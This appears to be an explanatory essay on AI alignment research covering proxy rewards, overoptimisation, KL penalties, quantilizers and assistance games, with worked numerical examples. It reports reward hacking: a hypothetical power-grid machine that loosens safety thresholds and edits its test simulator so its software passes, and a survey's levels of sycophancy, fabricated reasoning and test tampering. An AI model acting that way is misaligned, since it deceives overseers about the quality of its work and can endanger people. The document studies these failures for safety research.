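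### When the machine treats a means as an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a systematic error that machines could easily make, which is to mistake a means for an end. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, a helpful machine would look for healthier ice cream, but a machine that made this error would cook her more vegetables.

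Marklund and colleagues judge policies by their average reward per step. Their main example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability p, taking the machine to the instrumental goal. The reward there is −1, and the machine can either stay or move on to the terminal goal, which is what the human really wants. The terminal goal has a large reward M, and from there the machine returns to the common state.

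The best policy is to keep moving, which gives an average reward of p(M − 1)/(1 + 2p), or about 0.97 for M = 100 and p = 0.01. The worst is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, which gives an average of −1.

Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5. Under the proxy, staying there earns 5 per step and moving on earns about 1.03, so the machine stays and the human gets the worst possible result. Any reward above about 0.99 would cause the same failure. An error of 2 points, on a scale that goes up to 100, is therefore enough to make the machine choose the worst policy instead of the best.

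This is consistent with the reassuring bound. For average rewards, the same argument limits the regret to 2ε per step, which is 4 here, and the actual regret is 1.97. But the machine can reach the terminal goal so rarely that even the best policy earns less than 1 point per step. The error is therefore large compared with what the machine can achieve, even though it is small compared with M.

Marklund and colleagues prove this for any degree of confusion between means and ends. They consider proxies of the form

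(1 − w)·r + w·V*,

where r is the true reward of a state and V* is its value, counting the rewards it leads to later. For any positive w, however small, the machine gets stuck at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and p small enough. With w = 0.1, it is sufficient that M is above 900 and p below 1/30.

They also show how learning can produce such a proxy. In a common method, people compare two short stretches of behaviour, and the machine assumes they judge each stretch by its total reward. Suppose people also consider what they expect to happen afterwards. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the machine learns V* instead of r. In the three-state example with p = 0.01, it then gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01. The terminal goal is worth pursuing only if M is above 1, so the machine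 gets stuck in nearly every case where the goal is worth pursuing.

The learned reward gives the machine credit for reaching a state near the goal but doesn't subtract that credit when the machine leaves the state. The machine can therefore collect the reward for being nearly there over and over, much as it could repeatedly collect a bonus for cleaning a dirty kitchen. Potential shaping does subtract a state's value when the machine leaves it, so it can reward progress and still guide the machine towards the goal.

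Experiments provide some evidence of this outside the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues that trained machines to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key, which completes the level and ends the game. The machine climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Hand-written rewards can cause similar trouble. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist rewarded for getting closer to its goal learned to ride in circles around it.

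These are only games and simulations. Marklund and colleagues think their exact definition of confusing means with ends is probably too strict for real cases. They expect the failure where the machine can rarely revisit highly rewarding states but can easily linger in unrewarding ones that lead to them. Whether it can linger depends on its action space. If the machine in the three-state example had no way to stay at the instrumental goal, the proxy with the reward of 5 would lead it to the best policy, and the error would do no harm.

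## Why a more capable machine can do more harm with the same error

Suppose a machine can choose between two plans. Plan A is worth 5 to the human, plan B is worth 7, and the proxy objective scores both correctly. The machine picks B. Then a new tool makes plan C possible. The proxy scores C at 9, but its true value is −20. The machine picks C, and the human is 27 points worse off than before.

The proxy was always 29 points too high for plan C, but this did no harm while C was out of reach.

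A larger action space can never lower the best available proxy score, because the machine can still do whatever it did before. The true value has no such protection. The human loses whenever a new option beats the old choice on the proxy and is truly worth less. (A new option can also raise regret without making anybody worse off. If C were worth 12 and the proxy gave it 6, the machine would stay with B, and the regret would rise from 0 to 5.)

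Better predictions and more time to search, like extra actions, increase the number of options the machine can find and carry out.

### More search can help or hurt

Whether more capability helps the human depends on which plans the proxy ranks highest. For example, a hypothetical machine might draw some plans at random and carry out the one with the highest proxy score. The plans' true values follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy adds an independent error of the same size. On average, half of any proxy score is then real value and half is error. Plans with higher scores are therefore better on average, so the human can expect to gain whenever the machine draws more plans.

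Now let one plan in 10,000 be a trap, with a true value of −10 and a proxy score of 10.

| Plans compared | Average true value without traps | Average true value with traps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | −5.32 |

Someone who tested this machine with 10 plans and then with 100 would conclude that more search is better, and would probably never see a trap. With 10,000 plans, the machine finds a trap 63 percent of the time, and it always picks a trap when it finds one.

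### A proxy that leaves something out

That example assumes the traps exist. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows how limited resources and an incomplete proxy can alone produce bad options with high scores.

In the model, the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute the human cares about. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses more of them. The human always prefers more of each attribute. The proxy also rises with every attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one. Each attribute has a floor, its lowest possible level. The machine keeps changing the world until it can't raise the proxy further.

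If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could reduce it further and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a service that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

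The following starting values are invented, with all floors at zero, and the machine raises revenue and engagement together.

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Up to a proxy score of 10, the machine does exactly what the designer would want. A weaker machine that could not raise the score any further would look perfectly aligned. The final step in the table raises the proxy by only 0.14 but lowers the human's utility by 1.86. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version of the example, the human eventually ends up worse off no matter which two attributes the proxy includes.

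### How low the floors are

The human in this example ends up only slightly worse off than at the start. The loss can be unlimited, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem, only if at least one omitted attribute can fall very far.

The theorem also requires that, for any level of true value, the states that reach it within the resource limits, ignoring the floors, form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if the machine pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result must become either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns and rising resource requirements tend to produce this. Under this condition, for any level of true value, however low, there is a floor low enough that the machine ends up at or below that level.

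Among the feasible states that the human would accept, one has the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, the machine can reduce an omitted attribute in that state and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score further. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than any state the human would accept, so the machine doesn't stop at any of those.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 philosophy paper by Neth, has a simpler example that shows the role of the floors. The human's true value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy counts only happiness. The world starts at x = y = 3, with a true value of 6. If the floor for beauty is 0, the machine ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0, so the true value falls by about 1.75.

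With the floor lowered to −100, the machine ends with about 4.32 points of happiness and a true value of about −95.7. It has given up another 100 points of beauty for another 0.07 points of happiness.

Neth uses the example to criticise the theorem. If the world starts at x = y = 2 and the floor is 0, the theorem's condition holds, yet optimising the proxy leaves the human better off, raising the true value from 4 to 4.25, because the floor stops the machine in time. So we can't use the theorem to infer harm unless we know that the floors are low.

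He also thinks the condition excludes too much. It fails for any true objective with a limit on how bad things can get, but such a limit doesn't prevent the problem. If the true value is an S-shaped function of x + y that stays between 0 and 1, the machine still goes to the same corner, and the human still prefers a balance.

Neth's other concern is that the model covers only what he calls subset proxies, which leave out some attributes. A proxy might also include every attribute but weigh them all equally because nobody knows the right weights, or it might measure something the human doesn't care about but which usually accompanies what they want. So a designer who listed every attribute would not necessarily be safe, as the restaurant machine of Cross and colleagues showed.

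Neth still considers subset proxies worth studying, because limits on measurement produce them naturally. His own account starts from the premise that in the best feasible states, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. A machine that converges drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, so it can't end in a best state. This conclusion is weaker than unlimited loss, but it requires much weaker assumptions.

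### How many bits a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable machine about human preferences to make its objective safe. They study objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that produced them. These objectives are attractive because a designer can use them to ask for things nobody knows how to do, such as curing cancer.

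One example is a machine that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the software passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The machine loosens the thresholds to reduce shutdowns and edits the simulator so that the software still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after noticing them, but there are too many possible tricks to forbid them all in advance.

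To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid machine with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but nearly harmless. A supremely capable machine with an arbitrary objective rearranges the world into whatever state scores highest on that objective. True rewards lie between −1 and 1. In the cases they consider, the capable machine with an arbitrary objective earns close to 0, and acting without information earns clearly more. They choose a threshold between these two levels and call any result below it catastrophic.

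In their model, the designer fixes the proxy before the machine learns how its environment works. Then the machine learns this and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. To stay at or above the threshold T, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true objective:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [T·log₂(T/b) + (1 − T)·log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b))]

Here b is the baseline from optimising an arbitrary objective (its average true reward plus half the standard deviation), and p is the *attainability* of the easiest outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable machine could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the machine might be in.

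For example, if T = 0.5, b = 0.001 and the attainability is one in a million, the bracket comes to about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits.

The bracket reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups and only one group will be attainable. The proxy then has to favour a good enough outcome in every group, which takes about 4 bits per group.

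Four million bits is half a megabyte, roughly the text of a novel. If people provide this information by choosing one outcome from each pair that somebody else selected, each choice gives at most one bit, so they need to make at least 4 million choices. That would be expensive but possible.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real number to be far larger. For a coding machine, an outcome is a long record of prompts, data and logs. They estimate that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of them. If the bracket in the formula is one terabyte and T = 0.5, the baseline must be about 1 in 2^(16 trillion). Such a baseline is conceivable if outcomes are raw records, since nearly all possible records are noise, but people don't describe what they want record by record.

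The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the machine can't infer anything about other outcomes from learning that one is bad. Real preferences aren't independent in this way. For example, someone who doesn't want a kitchen fire on Monday doesn't want one on Tuesday either.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and address it with a second theorem, which groups outcomes into known cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the chance of reaching a cell instead of a single outcome. They argue that grouping may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. If all the outcomes in a cell are attainable in the same environments, and the result of each action is certain, the cell is no easier to reach than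 any single outcome in it.

I doubt this holds for the cells people care about. The cell "the kitchen is clean and nobody is hurt" includes outcomes attainable under very different conditions, and a capable machine could nearly always reach one of them. If p were one half, the bound would be about 8 bits. So the result depends on whether human values divide outcomes into a few broad cells or billions of narrow ones, and the theorem doesn't determine which. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work.

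### What experiments have found

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave machines flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments. They varied the size of the machine's network, how finely it could control its actions, how accurately it could observe, and how long it trained. More capable machines often earned more proxy reward but less true reward than weaker ones.

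In some cases the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain level of capability. In a traffic control task, the true objective was a short average commute, and the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks learned to let cars merge onto the motorway. Larger ones learned to block the entrance, so that the cars already on the motorway drove fast while the others waited. A designer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would not have expected this.

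Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied language models in the same year, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring human preferences at every step would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the human. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments and then optimised language models against these proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, but the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell.

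For best-of-N, in which the machine writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, they fitted the gain in true reward with the curve

d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the machine has moved from its starting policy. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger proxy models did better.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also compares language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimised against the same proxy. The larger model gained less but didn't overoptimise more. So a larger model isn't automatically more dangerous with a given proxy. The danger also depends on how far the model is optimised, and a small model can be optimised heavily.

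*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more recent work, sorts the ways models exploit flawed rewards into four levels. At the lowest level, models make their answers longer or agree with the user, because such answers tend to score well. At the second, they reach an answer by a shortcut and make up the reasoning, which works when the reward depends only on the final answer. At the third, they exploit the biases of whatever judges them, and at the highest, they tamper with the tests or tools that produce the score.

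Wang and colleagues expect models to move up these levels as they become more capable. The level a model can reach also depends on its available actions, since a model that can only write text can flatter its judge but can't rewrite a test without access to the files. The classification doesn't measure how quickly the losses grow. The recent models differ from the older ones in rewards and training as well as capability, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of capability alone than the 2022 experiments, which deliberately varied it.

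### Holding the machine back

If too much optimisation causes the harm, designers can limit it. With language models, they usually do this by penalising the model for moving away from a base policy, which is how it behaved before the optimisation. The standard measure of this distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the model more often does things that the base policy rarely does.

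Let P₀(x) be the probability that the base policy picks option x, f̂(x) the proxy score and λ the strength of the penalty. The best policy under the penalty picks x with a probability proportional to

P₀(x)·exp(f̂(x)/λ).

Return to the three plans, and suppose the base policy picks A and B equally often and C once in a thousand times.

| Penalty λ | Chance of plan C | Average proxy score | Average true value |
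|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.1% | 6.00 | 5.97 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 6.79 | 6.42 |
| 0.5 | 9.7% | 7.16 | 4.35 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 8.71 | −16.1 |

With λ = 1 the human does better than with no optimisation, despite the 29-point error. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Some proxy and penalty strength will let the machine beat the best uninformed policy, however few bits the designer can provide. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how good they really are.

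This works because, under a strong penalty, the proxy only needs to be right on average about ordinary behaviour. When the penalty weight λ is large, the gain in true value is approximately the covariance of the proxy and the true value under the base policy, divided by λ. As λ shrinks, the outcome depends more on the options the proxy scores highest, and a proxy that is right on average may still be wrong about those.

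The law doesn't specify which λ the designer should use. The proxy score rises all the way down the table, so the designer can't tell from it that the true value has peaked.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the true reward a language model loses by optimising a proxy under this kind of penalty. The proxy's error appears in the formula as exp(error/λ). Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the base policy, but the proxy scores one of them 1 point too high. With λ = 1, the optimised model gives that answer 2.7 times as often as the other, and with λ = 0.1 about 22,000 times as often. An error that is the same for every answer has no effect.

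Their experiments instead measured how close current methods come to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. On summarising Reddit posts and giving safe answers to harmful prompts, best-of-N came close to the limit with N up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, fell well short. Monteiro Paes and colleagues see this gap as room for improvement. A better algorithm would get more proxy reward for the same divergence, but whether that benefits the human depends on how good the proxy is at judging the outputs that earn the extra reward.

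They also prove that averaging several reward models reduces the loss in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, so a hundred models would leave about a tenth of it. The proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average. If the people who provided the training data all preferred longer answers, every model would learn that preference, and averaging wouldn't remove it.

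A KL penalty also gives little protection against rare but enormous errors. Suppose the base policy gives some worthless answer once in a trillion times, and the proxy scores it at a million. If the machine always gives this answer, the KL divergence is only 27.6, so with λ = 1 the penalty is 27.6 points against a gain of nearly a million. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that KL penalties don't solve the problem when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

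Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's options by proxy score and picks at random from the top share q, using the base policy's probabilities, so no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy, however high its score. With q = 10 percent, the machine with the three plans picks C one time in a hundred, and the average true value is 6.73. With q = 1 percent, it picks C one time in ten, and the average falls to 4.3.

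This protection also makes the machine less likely to choose new plans that are good. If plan C had really been worth 9, the quantilizer with q = 10 percent would still have picked it only once in a hundred times, because it can't distinguish an excellent new plan from a harmful one that looks just as good. This is a serious drawback if the machine was built to do things that humans can't.

Early stopping, which limits how long the machine can learn or optimise, has a similar drawback. The recommendation service would ideally stop at a proxy score of 10, but its designer would have to measure diversity and well-being to know that. If these were easy to measure, the designer could have included them in the proxy.

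Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to limit the damage while still letting the machine optimise. One is to have the machine leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Gains on a suitable proxy are then real gains for the human, but the machine has to avoid affecting things that nobody has told it about. The other is to let the human change the proxy regularly. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources. Otherwise it might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue, and in the worst case the human's best option is to switch it off immediately.

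If the machine isn't wasteful, the human should choose the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the recommendation example, a little extra attention to revenue or engagement initially adds seven times as much value as the same attention to diversity or well-being, so the original proxy is the right one to start with. At 5 points each, extra attention to any of the four attributes adds the same value, and the human should stop the machine.

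Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each round of this process leaves the human better off, as long as the machine changes the world slowly compared with how often the human checks. The process converges to the best possible state if the human can also, in each round, have the machine trade only between the most and least valuable attributes and keep the others fixed. A faster machine requires more frequent checks. If the recommendation service's true value rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.14 between two checks, the human finds out only after the loss.

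## What a human's choices reveal when the machine has other options

Most people who use machines never write a reward function, so the machine has to infer what they want mainly from what they do, while it is already acting for them. The assistance game models this situation.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by eight components. The right-hand column gives an invented version of the kitchen in which the human can also wash up by hand.

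| Component | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Clean or dirty |
| Aᴴ | The human's actions | Wash up by hand, or go to bed |
| Aᴿ | The machine's actions | Run the dishwasher, or leave it off |
| T | The dynamics, which depend on both parties' actions | Clean tomorrow if either of them acts |
| Θ | The possible values of θ, which describes what the human wants | How much the human minds noise |
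| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | Points for a clean morning, minus points for noise and effort |
| P₀ | The probabilities of the starting states and values of θ | How common it is to mind noise |
| γ | The discount factor | 0.9 |

Both parties know P₀, but only the human knows θ. At every step they see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. Each has its own action set, and the definition doesn't require the two sets to overlap.

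The human and the machine share a reward, so the human gains from teaching and the machine gains from learning. The designer doesn't have to add either as a goal. Economists study a similar relationship between employers and employees, but employees have goals of their own, whereas the machine in this game has none. Any conflict comes from the machine's lack of information. Fern and colleagues had already modelled a helper that must discover a hidden goal, but they treated the human as part of the environment, which gave the human no reason to teach.

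The model is deliberately simple. In the interview *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), Hadfield-Menell says that it assumes fixed preferences and a fully observed world, and that neither assumption should be taken as accurate. He wanted to define what it means for a human and a machine to act rationally as one system, since a machine's performance depends on how somebody instructed it.

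### Whose coffee?

Suppose a machine watches a human every morning, infers that coffee earns a high reward, and adopts the human's reward function as its own. Hadfield-Menell, interviewed on the podcast AXRP in 2021, describes such a machine washing its own face and then trying to drink coffee. A useful machine would have the coffee ready by the time the human had washed.

In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the human has coffee, no matter who made it. The machine's aim is always to maximise the human's reward, and watching the human only changes its estimate of θ.

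This mistake is easy to fix. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were more concerned about the assumption that the human is only trying to do the task efficiently. A person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the machine where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left too long on the hot plate.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game about office supplies to show how much an efficient human can leave out. The human makes something first, and then the machine does. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The machine starts with a uniform prior over θ.

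The human can make two items in total, while the machine can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

| | Staples only | Some of each | Paperclips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's options (paperclips, staples) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Value | 2(1 − θ) | 1 | 2θ |
| Machine's options (paperclips, staples) | (0, 90) | (50, 50) | (90, 0) |
| Value | 90(1 − θ) | 50 | 90θ |

If the machine knew θ, it would make 50 of each whenever their total value, 50, was at least as much as both 90θ and 90(1 − θ), which is true when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9. The mixture is optimal over this range because it yields 100 items instead of 90.

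The human always makes two items. If they consider only the value of their own output, they will make one of each only when 1 is at least as large as both 2θ and 2(1 − θ), which is true only at θ = 0.5. A human with θ = 0.49 therefore makes two staples, and so does a human with θ = 0.1. The machine should respond differently to these two people, but it can't tell them apart by their choices.

When the machine sees two staples, it can infer only that θ is below 0.5. The average of the remaining values is 0.25, so the machine makes 90 staples. This is a mistake for the human with θ = 0.49, who could have prevented it.

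| Human makes | Worth | Machine responds with | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

By mixing, the human gives up 0.02 points of their own output and raises the total by 4.08.

This is worthwhile only when θ is close enough to 0.5. If the human makes staples and the machine follows, the total is 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ). If both mix, the total is 51. The human is indifferent when

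92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

By symmetry, the upper threshold is 51/92, or about 0.554. A human who takes the machine's response into account therefore mixes when θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. The machine's response is still the best one. If the human makes two staples, θ is below 0.446, so the machine should still make staples, and if the human mixes, θ is 0.5 on average, so the machine should mix. This pair of policies is an *equilibrium* because neither party can improve the total by changing its policy alone.

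The human's range is slightly narrower than the machine's, which starts at 4/9 (about 0.444). At θ = 0.445, the machine would gain 0.05 points by mixing, but the human would have to give up 0.11 points to signal that mixing is better.

Averaged over all values of θ, teaching the machine adds little. The total is 69 points if the human ignores the machine, 69.27 in the equilibrium, and 69.28 if the machine knows θ from the start. Teaching recovers nearly all the points that the machine's ignorance would have lost, but that loss is small because most humans have strong enough preferences. The benefit goes to humans who are close to indifferent, for whom the total rises from about 46 to 51.

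Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that in some games, when the machine treats the human's behavior as an expert performance, the human does better by not performing as an expert would. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens or how much difference it makes.

### When the options match

The problem would disappear if each of the machine's options were exactly 45 times one of the human's (90 staples, 45 of each or 90 paperclips), so the machine's greater speed isn't the cause. With these options, the machine should mix only at θ = 0.5, as the human does. The human would still make two staples at both θ = 0.49 and θ = 0.1, but the machine wouldn't need to tell these cases apart, because it should make 90 staples in both.

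The human's choice only needs to separate the cases in which the machine should act differently. If the machine's options rank in the same order as the human's for every θ, the machine can select its best option from an efficient human's choice alone, without estimating θ.

*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) argues that matching the human's reward function is enough for alignment when the human and the machine have the same action set, but not when they perform separate tasks. In the experiment, 12 engineering students searched a simulated town for threats. At each site, the machine advised them whether to use an armoured robot, which was safer but slower. The students trusted the machine most, and followed its advice most often, when it learned how they weighed health against time and used those weights itself.

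Their claim is reasonable for an adviser. The machine recommends an action to the human, who carries it out and lives with the result, so there is no danger of the machine protecting its own health. With coffee, this danger exists even if both can lift a cup. Identical action sets are therefore sufficient only if the reward function also specifies who benefits. The machine must also have learned the right function. Bhat and colleagues measured trust and agreement but did not test this directly.

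### Demonstrations that teach

A machine can need more information than an efficient human provides, even when both can take the same actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared ways of demonstrating in their navigation task, in which a simulated human moves across a grid before the machine does. Both can move in the same four directions, but the machine starts from a random position. Several hills and valleys of reward cover the grid. The machine is given the locations of their centres but not their heights or depths.

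An expert who wants only to collect reward goes straight to the area with the highest reward and stays there. The machine learns where that area is and little else, which doesn't help it much if it starts far away. In one example with two good areas, a human who is trying to teach the machine visits both, and the machine's estimate of the rewards is much closer to the truth.

To find an instructive path τ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues maximise

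φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ(θ) − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) records how much time the path spends near each centre, so the first term is the reward the human collects along the path. φ(θ) is the average record the machine would expect from somebody with reward parameters θ. The second term penalises paths whose record differs from φ(θ), and η sets how much reward the human will give up to show the machine what θ is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, once with 3 centres and once with 10. In both cases, the instructive paths led to lower regret than the expert paths, more accurate reward parameters and better predictions of behaviour. The last two advantages were larger with 3 centres, which the researchers take as a sign that a simpler reward function is easier to teach.

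The simulated human knew exactly how the machine would interpret each path, so this is close to the best case for teaching. Even so, the human taught best when the machine allowed for some human mistakes, because many reward functions have the same optimal path.

### When performing well isn't enough

In the paperclip game, the human gives up a little to show the machine what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a game in which the human gives up nothing by teaching, but may have no way to get what they want if they don't teach.

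A human and a machine are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the next block and the machine places the last. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

Suppose the machine assumes that the human builds as if alone and picks at random when two moves are equally good. A human who wants A always places a block at the side, while a human who wants B does so half the time. If b is the machine's initial belief in A and it sees a block at the side, its new belief is

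b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b).

With b = 0.2, the machine's new belief in A is only one third. B is still more likely, so the machine puts its block on top and completes B. If the human had put their block on top instead, the machine would have been certain of B and added a block at the side, which also completes B. Whenever b is below one third, a human who wants A gets B wherever they put their block.

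The calculation already assumes that the human makes no mistakes, so more careful building wouldn't help. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*. It occurs whenever the best action for the true goal is also a best action for some other goal that the machine considers possible.

A human who wants B can solve this problem by always putting the first block on top. This loses no points, because the order doesn't matter for B. A machine that expects this habit can conclude from a first block at the side that the human wants A, however unlikely A seemed before. Both shapes then earn the full 2 points.

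Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive this convention from a human who builds as if alone and a machine that learns from that human but sometimes responds at random. They then work out how a second human would act to get the best response from this machine, and how a second machine should interpret the second human. They prove that this one round of reasoning reaches an optimal pair of policies in games where each goal ends up with its own actions and the human loses nothing by signalling.

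However, the second human's preference for the right signal can be extremely weak. With b = 0.2 and a first machine whose reliability β is 10, a human who wants A gains only about 0.0025 points by placing the block at the side instead of on top. A perfectly rational human would still place it at the side, but a real one would hardly notice the difference.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also compare the convention to a *focal point*, a solution that people settle on because it stands out, such as noon for a meeting. This is a more plausible reason for real people to adopt the convention, since somebody building A alone would place a block at the side anyway. Their evidence comes from calculations with model humans, so it doesn't show whether real builders would follow the convention.

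### Do people teach?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected experienced users to adapt their demonstrations to help the machine learn. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments from 2016 on whether people do this for each other.

In the first, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others for how well a partner did after watching them. Some routes could have led to either of two goals until the last moment, while others made the goal clear early. People whose bonus depended on their partner chose the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those whose bonus depended only on reaching the goal.

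In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or cost points, and the participants knew which. Those who had to teach somebody else stepped on safe colours even though they could have used plain tiles, and sometimes walked back and forth between them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those who were not teaching. The two groups earned about the same number of points.

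Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are just doing the task. It recovered the rewards more accurately from the paths of people who were teaching than from those of people who were just doing the task. So a machine can benefit from teaching without assuming that the human is teaching, and making that assumption is risky if the human isn't.

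In *Show or Tell?* (2020), people didn't seem to teach by demonstration. Most demonstrators played for the highest score, and their scores didn't differ significantly from those of people playing alone. Even in rounds where they scored less than they could have, the analysis found no clear teaching strategy, such as collecting a single object to show its value. They may have avoided this because it would have lowered their score, whereas Ho's participants could wander over safe tiles without penalty. People who could type messages described which objects were valuable.

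### Agreeing on what a choice means

An equilibrium requires each party to know how the other will act, but real people don't compute equilibrium strategies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this. Their optimal pair of policies is the best the human and machine can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. The researchers call it clearly infeasible to program both parties that way, and they leave how two independent parties come to coordinate for future work.

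In the paperclip game, the human can do badly if the human and the machine follow different conventions. Under the first convention, making paperclips is a request for paperclips, so a human who cares only about paperclips makes 2 and the machine adds 90, for a total of 92. In another equilibrium, the meanings are swapped, and the human makes staples to request paperclips. This gives the human 90 points, and neither party can do better by changing its policy alone. If the human follows the first convention and the machine follows the second, the human makes 2 paperclips, the machine makes 90 staples, and the human gets only 2 points.

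Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that equilibria in these games need careful interpretation. He thinks they are most useful for finding limits. If the machine remains uncertain about something important even when both parties play optimally, it needs more interaction before anyone deploys it.

In principle, a human could communicate any reward function by using movements as a code, with left for 0 and right for 1. Hadfield-Menell points out that such codes carry a lot of information but are brittle. A slight mismatch between the human's code and the one the machine expects could make the machine minimise what the human wants. An ordinary demonstration carries less information, but it relies only on people doing roughly what they want, and their mistakes tend to be smaller when more is at stake.

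People's cognitive limits also restrict what they can teach a machine. To specify everything it should do, a person would have to consider every situation it might face, including ones too unfamiliar to imagine. But people do adapt to machines they use often. Hadfield-Menell mentions users of recommendation services who avoid clicking on something because they know clicking will bring them more of it.

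Repeated interaction might therefore solve part of the coordination problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let a human and a machine with separate action sets learn nearly optimal policies without central control. The guarantee applies to a human who follows one of these algorithms, but people learn in their own ways.

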